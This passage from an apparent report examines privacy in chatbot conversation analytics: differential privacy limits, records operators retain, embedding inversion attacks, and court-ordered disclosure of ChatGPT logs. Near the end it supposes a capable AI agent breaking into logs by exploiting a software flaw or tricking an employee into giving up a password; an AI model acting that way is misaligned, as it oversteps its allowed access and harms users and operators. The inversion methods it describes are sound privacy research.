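Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, but people tend to have several conversations about something that worries them. If the baker had 20 conversations about the bankruptcy, removing all of them would be like removing one conversation 20 times, so an ε of 1 for each conversation becomes 20 for the baker. The odds could then grow by a factor of 485 million. The baker would want a guarantee for data sets that differ by everything one user wrote. Liu and colleagues leave this user-level protection to future work.

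According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), many private algorithms in their basic form protect only one example at a time. To protect a user who has several conversations, an operator can keep up to K of them and add more noise, but *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) shows that the same guarantee then requires K times as much noise. The operator can instead keep one randomly chosen conversation from each user. This needs no extra noise but biases the results, which then describe the average user and not the average conversation. A topic that a few people discuss every day would seem much rarer than it is.

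Capping is harder still when a record belongs to several people, as when the baker and an accountant share a chat. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that keeps such a record only if all its owners agree, so that nobody goes over their limit.

Even a limit on how much each upload can contribute may reveal private information if it is calculated from the uploads themselves. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private system that Google runs to analyze data from people's devices. The system limits how many categories one upload can affect, and it can set that limit automatically at about the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. If it calculated the percentile exactly, an attacker could surround a target's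 upload with 82 fake ones that touched one category and 17 that touched two. The target's upload would then be the 83rd of 100 when ranked by number of categories, and the limit would reveal whether it had touched one category or two. To prevent this, the system estimates the percentile with noise, using a separate random portion of the uploads.

That system currently protects one upload from one device. Cheu and colleagues plan to let operators regroup uploads by user and period, so that the guarantee could cover everything a person did in a week. For someone who used a product all year, the guarantee would still weaken each week because of composition.

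### How DP-SPIN caps each user's influence

Urania is hard to fix by adding a cap at the end, because one user's conversations can affect the centres, sizes and keyword counts of many clusters. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) avoids this problem by not using clusters. Its method, DP-SPIN, starts from a list of concepts that the operator draws up from public or separate data before looking at the protected text.

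Software matches each record to a few of these concepts (three in the main experiments) and gives them weights that add up to at most 1. It then adds up each user's weights. If a user's total, T, is more than a fixed limit, B, the software multiplies all of that user's weights by B/T.

Suppose 12 of the baker's 20 conversations are entirely about bankruptcy and the other 8 are entirely about recipes, giving weights of 12 and 8. With B = 1, the software scales these down to 0.6 and 0.4. Removing the baker then changes the totals for all concepts by at most 1 combined, and the same limit applies to someone with 2,000 conversations. DP-SPIN adds noise in proportion to B, publishes the highest-ranking concepts with their noisy totals, and has a model write a summary from only those concepts and totals.

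Post-processing keeps a summary private but doesn't make it accurate, so Razeghi adds a checker that rejects any draft mentioning a concept, comparison or ranking that the published numbers don't support.

Razeghi tested DP-SPIN on consumer complaints to a US financial regulator, Amazon reviews of beauty products and Yelp reviews of restaurants. The complaints had no user identifiers, so Razeghi could test user-level protection only on the reviews. There, with B = 1 and ten published concepts, the versions that added noise to every concept kept nearly all of the weight that an analysis without noise would have captured. None of the three data sets contained chatbot conversations. Reviews are short and mostly stick to one subject, whereas a conversation can cover several unrelated ones, so the result may not carry over to conversations.

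DP-SPIN also cannot reveal a theme nobody expected, which is the main drawback of any list written in advance. The summary of the Yelp reviews included themes such as long waits, friendly staff and Mexican food, all of which were already on the list.

### Rare topics, large ε and untidy records

Analysts mainly complain that differential privacy removes the unusual cases they most want to see. When Razeghi planted a few records about a concept already on the list, DP-SPIN seldom published the concept, though it did so more often as the number of records grew. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a safety team wants an alert whenever someone asks for help with something extremely dangerous, and accepts a false alarm in 1% of runs. At ε = 1, a single dangerous conversation could set off the alert in at most 2.7% of runs. Better engineering cannot raise that limit, because hiding one conversation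 and detecting it are opposite goals. A team that needs to find individual cases has to look at the records under different rules.

Better designs recover a good deal of information about topics that are merely uncommon. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) had a model suggest likely categories from general knowledge, to fill in those too rare to discover privately. Their system then publishes invented records whose statistics resemble those of the real ones. To compare systems, they had an AI agent answer analysts' questions using only what each system had published. The table gives the share of questions about WildChat that the agent answered correctly.

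| Total ε | Urania | SHIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 53.3% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 58.7% |

Urania's score hardly changes with ε, so noise can't be the main reason it scored poorly on this test. The questions were about detailed categories and combinations of attributes, and Urania's broad descriptions give little information on either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed SHIP for this kind of question and that their reference answers may favour it, because both SHIP and the answers use three-level categories. SHIP also protects single records, not users, and it did badly on long sequences of topics within a conversation because nearly every long sequence is rare.

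Operators can call an analysis "differentially private" even at values of ε that guarantee very little, so it is reasonable to ask any operator for its total ε and for what counts as one record. But random sampling can make a moderate ε much more useful. Suppose each eligible conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of entering the analysis, and attackers do not know which ones did. The baker's conversation then has no effect in 399 cases out of 400, so it can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most 399/400 + e^ε/400. At ε = 5, this factor is about 1.37, compared with 148 without sampling, and a 1% belief could rise to only about 1.4%. At ε = 25, the factor would still be about 180 million. An operator that already samples, as Anthropic does, could therefore get a strong guarantee from an amount of noise that would give a weak one without sampling, although 20 conversations from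 the same baker would weaken it.

The hardest objection to answer is that one secret can be spread across several users' conversations. If the accountant also mentions the $312,400 debt, the secret depends on two users' conversations, and the limit for it is 2ε. If 300 employees ask about their firm's unannounced closure, the limit for the firm is 300ε, which is too weak to protect it even though each employee is still protected. Noise would also not have hidden the open-source project that the Imperial College researchers recognised, because many users had contributed its wording.

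Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that tools for protecting the prompts people send to a model will mislead people if they use a single scheme for every use, because what needs protecting depends on the situation. They also found that none of the 11 publicly available tools they examined used differential privacy, despite its popularity in research. In conversation analytics, however, treating every conversation alike has the advantage that nobody has to decide which details are sensitive. Clio's auditor got that decision wrong when it passed descriptions that named a patient's disease.

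### What the limit leaves open

Readers can still learn about people in general from a differentially private report. In the table where 19 of the 20 bakery owners in a district had asked about bankruptcy, noise at ε = 1 would leave the published figure at 18, 19 or 20 about 80% of the time. A neighbour who read one of those figures would still be nearly certain that the baker had asked. An operator that wants to prevent this has to choose not to publish such a narrow table.

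Liu and colleagues' guarantee for Urania covers only the summaries that leave the system. Urania processes every conversation in full to produce them, and the operator can keep the originals, so the noise does not limit the operator's access to the text. Hiding the text from the operator requires other measures, such as the secure hardware in Google's analytics system.

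## The records that remain behind the aggregate

Publishing a cluster summary doesn't delete the conversations it summarizes. The baker's conversation may be one of a thousand grouped under the title "Explain bankruptcy options for small businesses", but the original stays on the operator's servers, including the $312,400 figure. The analysis also creates new records about the conversation, which the operator may keep too.

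### What the operator may still hold

The table lists the records that a pipeline like Clio could leave behind and who can access each one under the rules that Tamkin and colleagues describe.

| Record | What it holds about the baker | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | Everything the baker typed, including the debt | A small number of authorised staff |
| Facet | The request in a sentence or two, perhaps with the debt | The same staff |
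| Embedding | 768 numbers that software computed from the facet | The same staff |
| Cluster membership | That this conversation is in the insolvency cluster | The same staff |
| Account link | Whose conversation it is | Staff cleared to see safety results |
| Cluster summary | A topic that many users share | Analysts, research partners and sometimes the public |

Clio processes conversations in a restricted environment, and only the clusters leave it. Staff with access to that environment can open the individual records in a cluster. They could not if the software discarded the link between a cluster and its conversations after writing the cluster's title.

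It is harder to find out how long these records last. Tamkin and colleagues refer readers to Anthropic's general retention policies, and Anthropic's help page on Clio gives no retention periods. A policy on chats may not cover facets and embeddings, which are separate records. If the baker deleted the conversation but the operator kept the facet, the operator would still have a record of the bankruptcy plan.

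The Imperial College audit did not test any of this. Anthropic excludes its own handling of user data, its internal use of the system and the security of its servers from the threat model behind the audit.

### Clio's safety mode

When Anthropic runs Clio to find people who break its rules, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the auditor, and it keeps the links to accounts. These runs also include some traffic from developers who use Claude through its API, which the published research excludes.

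Without a minimum size, a cluster can contain just one person's conversations. A cluster with only the baker's conversation would stay in the results, and its title would describe what the baker had asked.

Tamkin and colleagues describe how staff went from aggregate patterns to individual accounts in the months before the 2024 US elections. Claude first picked out conversations about US politics and voting, and Clio clustered them. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. The trust and safety team reviewed others more closely, often through more Clio runs and a limited amount of reading. It then removed some accounts, mostly for producing campaign material.

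In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for one such violation, but it removed these accounts because they were working together.

Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. Designated staff review suspicious clusters and can read conversations that its systems have flagged for breaking the usage policy. This protects users from a misleading cluster title, but false alarms can reduce users' privacy. Tamkin and colleagues found that safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés contain so many personal details. A classifier that wrongly flagged the baker's question as a plan to cheat creditors could lead a reviewer to read the whole conversation.

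Human reviewers also read the full text of 100 randomly chosen conversations to test the accuracy of Clio's summaries, but they saw no metadata.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Researchers have found ways to turn embeddings back into words, which they call embedding inversion. An operator might still consider an embedding safer to keep than text because people can't read it. But an embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits, while a facet of 200 letters holds only about 200 bits by the earlier estimate, so the embedding has more than enough bits to specify the sentence.

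*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that an early attack by Song and Raghunathan recovered words from an embedding but not their order. In 2023 Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in their main test.

The method, as *ctELM* (2026) explains it, works by guessing and correcting. One model makes a first guess at the text from the embedding alone. The attacker embeds that guess and gives a second model, the corrector, three things: the target embedding, the guess and the guess's own embedding. The corrector edits the wording to bring the two embeddings closer together. If φ is the embedding model, e the stored embedding and xₜ the guess after t rounds, each round computes

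xₜ₊₁ = corrector(e, xₜ, φ(xₜ)).

For the baker's facet, the first guess might be "how a café owner can declare bankruptcy". Later rounds might change the café to a bakery and add the partner.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 in each of five categories. It worked best on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, recovering 47.4% of health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing.

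These rates do not measure how often an attacker would learn something sensitive, as Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge. A reconstruction that names the right disease counts as a failure if one word is wrong, and a perfect reconstruction may contain nothing private. The rates also may not apply to the baker's facet, which is about 100 characters long, beyond the range they tested. Vec2text is known mainly for recovering short texts.

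An attacker also needs more than the stolen embeddings. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews reconstruction attacks, all of which require either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. That requirement has become easier to meet. Zero2Text, a 2026 method, needs no leaked texts and no inversion model trained in advance. A language model proposes candidate sentences, and the attacker uses the embedding model's outputs to tell which ones are getting closer to the original text.

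If the embedding model is public, access to it is no obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues cite all-mpnet-base-v2, which anyone can run on their own computer. Someone who obtained embeddings from that model could also test guesses directly. If they suspected that a facet mentioned a debt of about $300,000, they could embed thousands of versions of the sentence with different sums and see which came closest to the facet's embedding.

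Inversion adds little risk in Clio's case because Clio embeds the facets and not the conversations. An attacker who inverted an embedding perfectly would get only the facet. The risk is greater for a system that embeds users' own messages, for example to let an assistant search past chats. An operator that deleted those messages but kept the embeddings would still have an imperfect copy of the text. Elaasar and Lopes recommend that operators assess the risk of inversion and control access to stored embeddings.

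### When a court orders the logs

An operator's privacy rules bind its staff, but a court can order the operator to give the records to someone else. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other news organisations later joined. They wanted conversations that could show how ChatGPT had used their articles.

In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty ended for new chats that September.

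OpenAI (2025) explained in a court brief that it compresses old conversations and moves them offline, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. To find every chat that mentioned the Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations. The news organisations first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million.

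The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. It leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and those of Enterprise customers. The news organisations chose the conversations in August 2025, so OpenAI had kept some of them for more than two and a half years.

OpenAI objected to handing over the whole sample. The news organisations had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were particularly relevant to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI proposed to search for those and to answer questions about the rest with classifier output instead of the conversations themselves.

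Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. She reasoned that chats containing copied articles were relevant to the news organisations' claims, and that the other chats were relevant to OpenAI's defence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's argument about users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

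Before the handover, OpenAI removed names, contact details and identifying numbers. It told the court that this process was not designed to remove private facts that do not identify anyone, such as details of a user's finances or immigration status. OpenAI had reason to stress this weakness because it was trying to avoid the handover, but the weakness is real. If the baker's conversation had been in the sample, the trade, the partner and the plan would probably have stayed in the text. So would the $312,400 debt, since it is not an identifying number. Someone could then use these details to try to match the transcript to a real bakery owner. A strict confidentiality order governs what the recipients may do with the logs, but the revealing details remain in the text.

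In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe these conversations as anonymous and "recently discovered", and report that the parties had not yet discussed privacy safeguards for them.

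In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence, relying on testimony from an OpenAI employee (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*), they also allege that OpenAI had built an internal database of about 78 million anonymised conversations before the Times sued, and that it redacted the 20 million so heavily that they were unusable. They accuse it, too, of deleting billions of outputs that it was under orders to keep.

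*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, in which a judge decides claims without a trial.

If the allegation about the internal database is true, it matters well beyond this case. OpenAI objected that compressed logs are hard to search, but a company that has unpacked, cleaned and labelled conversations for its own research has already done much of the work of making them searchable. A file of facets would be even easier to search, because each facet is a one-sentence description of what the user wanted. In a similar lawsuit, brought by music publishers against Anthropic, a court ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records, which OpenAI says Anthropic had volunteered.

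### Analytics that the operator cannot look inside

Google designed its system for analysing data from people's devices so that the company cannot see the raw data. According to Cheu and colleagues, the system processes the data in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer's hardware. The hardware encrypts a program's memory so that the server's owner cannot read it, and produces signed evidence of which program is running.

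Google uses the system for Recorder, a phone app that transcribes speech. The system analyses some transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone" (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*).

Before uploading a transcript, the phone checks that the program managing the encryption keys is running in protected hardware and that its software appears in a public log. The phone also checks that the log contains the access policy, which specifies which programs may process the upload and how much noise they must add. It then encrypts the transcript and sends it with the policy attached.

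On the server, the key manager gives decryption keys only to the programs in that policy. A small language model called Gemma reads each transcript and assigns it a topic, and the software resets the model between transcripts. Another program counts the topics and adds noise for differential privacy. Google's analysts receive only the noisy counts.

| Claim | Who can check it | What users must still trust |
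|---|---|---|
| The key manager runs the published software | The phone, before each upload | The hardware maker |
| Only listed programs can decrypt the upload | The phone checks the list, and anyone can inspect the code | That somebody competent inspects it |
| The released counts include the promised noise | Anyone, from the policy and the code | That the code has no undiscovered flaw |
| Uploads expire on time | Nobody outside Google | Google's clock and procedures |

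Cheu and colleagues assume that the hardware maker and the operator do not collude. Their system also doesn't yet protect against side channels, which are indirect clues such as the length of an encrypted file, the time a program takes or the order in which it uses memory. For example, a one-line reminder and an hour-long meeting produce encrypted files of very different sizes. Lagzdin and Ramage add that current protected hardware has known weaknesses. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a related design that combines the hardware with cryptography so that users depend less on any single safeguard.

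The policy does not fix the question that Gemma answers, so analysts can change the question without asking users again. They could even write one that singles out a particular person, and Google relies on the noise to hide the answer. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as ε = 1 for each user, but it covers only one upload, so someone who uploads several recordings has weaker protection than that description suggests.

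Under this design, Google also could not decrypt past uploads for a litigant, even under a court order, because the key manager releases keys only to the programs listed in the policy that came with each upload. A court might order Google to adopt a different policy, but phones would accept it only if it appeared in the public log, and it would apply only to later uploads.

Private analytics solves only part of the privacy problem for a cloud assistant, because the operator's servers still have to process the baker's question to answer it, and the operator usually stores the chat so that the baker can return to it. Some companies are therefore extending secure hardware to the assistant itself. Google says that no one but the user, not even Google, can access data in its Private AI Compute system. A forum post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, compares similar systems from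 Apple and Meta, and quotes OpenAI's plan to make private conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI.

An operator that cannot open conversations cannot investigate them as Anthropic's safety team does. It could still learn from noisy counts that many accounts were asking for the same search-engine keywords, but not which accounts to remove. A designer could let a program inside the protected hardware report suspected abusers, but the operator could then identify individuals again, and users would have to trust the rules for reporting.

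### Access and inference

Someone with permission to open the logs needs no special skill to learn the baker's secret. They could search for "bankruptcy" and read the $312,400 in the results. An AI agent with a tool that opens conversations could do the same, even if it runs on a small, cheap model.

A far more capable agent that has only the cluster summary may be better than a person at guessing that the baker is in trouble. But however long it reasons, it cannot deduce a figure that the summary leaves out.

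A capable agent might instead get access to the logs by exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee into sharing a password. It could then read the secret directly, and adding noise to the published summaries would not prevent this. Tighter permissions, encryption with keys that the operator does not hold, or earlier deletion of the logs might.

Clio's extractor, the model that writes the facets, reads every conversation in the sample but handles each one separately. A language model's internal parameters do not change as it writes a summary, so no information about the baker's debt carries over to the next conversation. Published code enforces this separation in Google's system, but in other systems it depends on whether the operator keeps records of the model's inputs and outputs, and whether the operator later trains a model on the conversations.

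The separation also limits what the model can combine. Suppose the baker and the accountant each ask the assistant about the same $312,400 debt, and the extractor keeps the figure in both facets. The model never sees the two conversations at once, so it cannot link them to the same business. An analyst who later searched the file of facets for the figure would find both.
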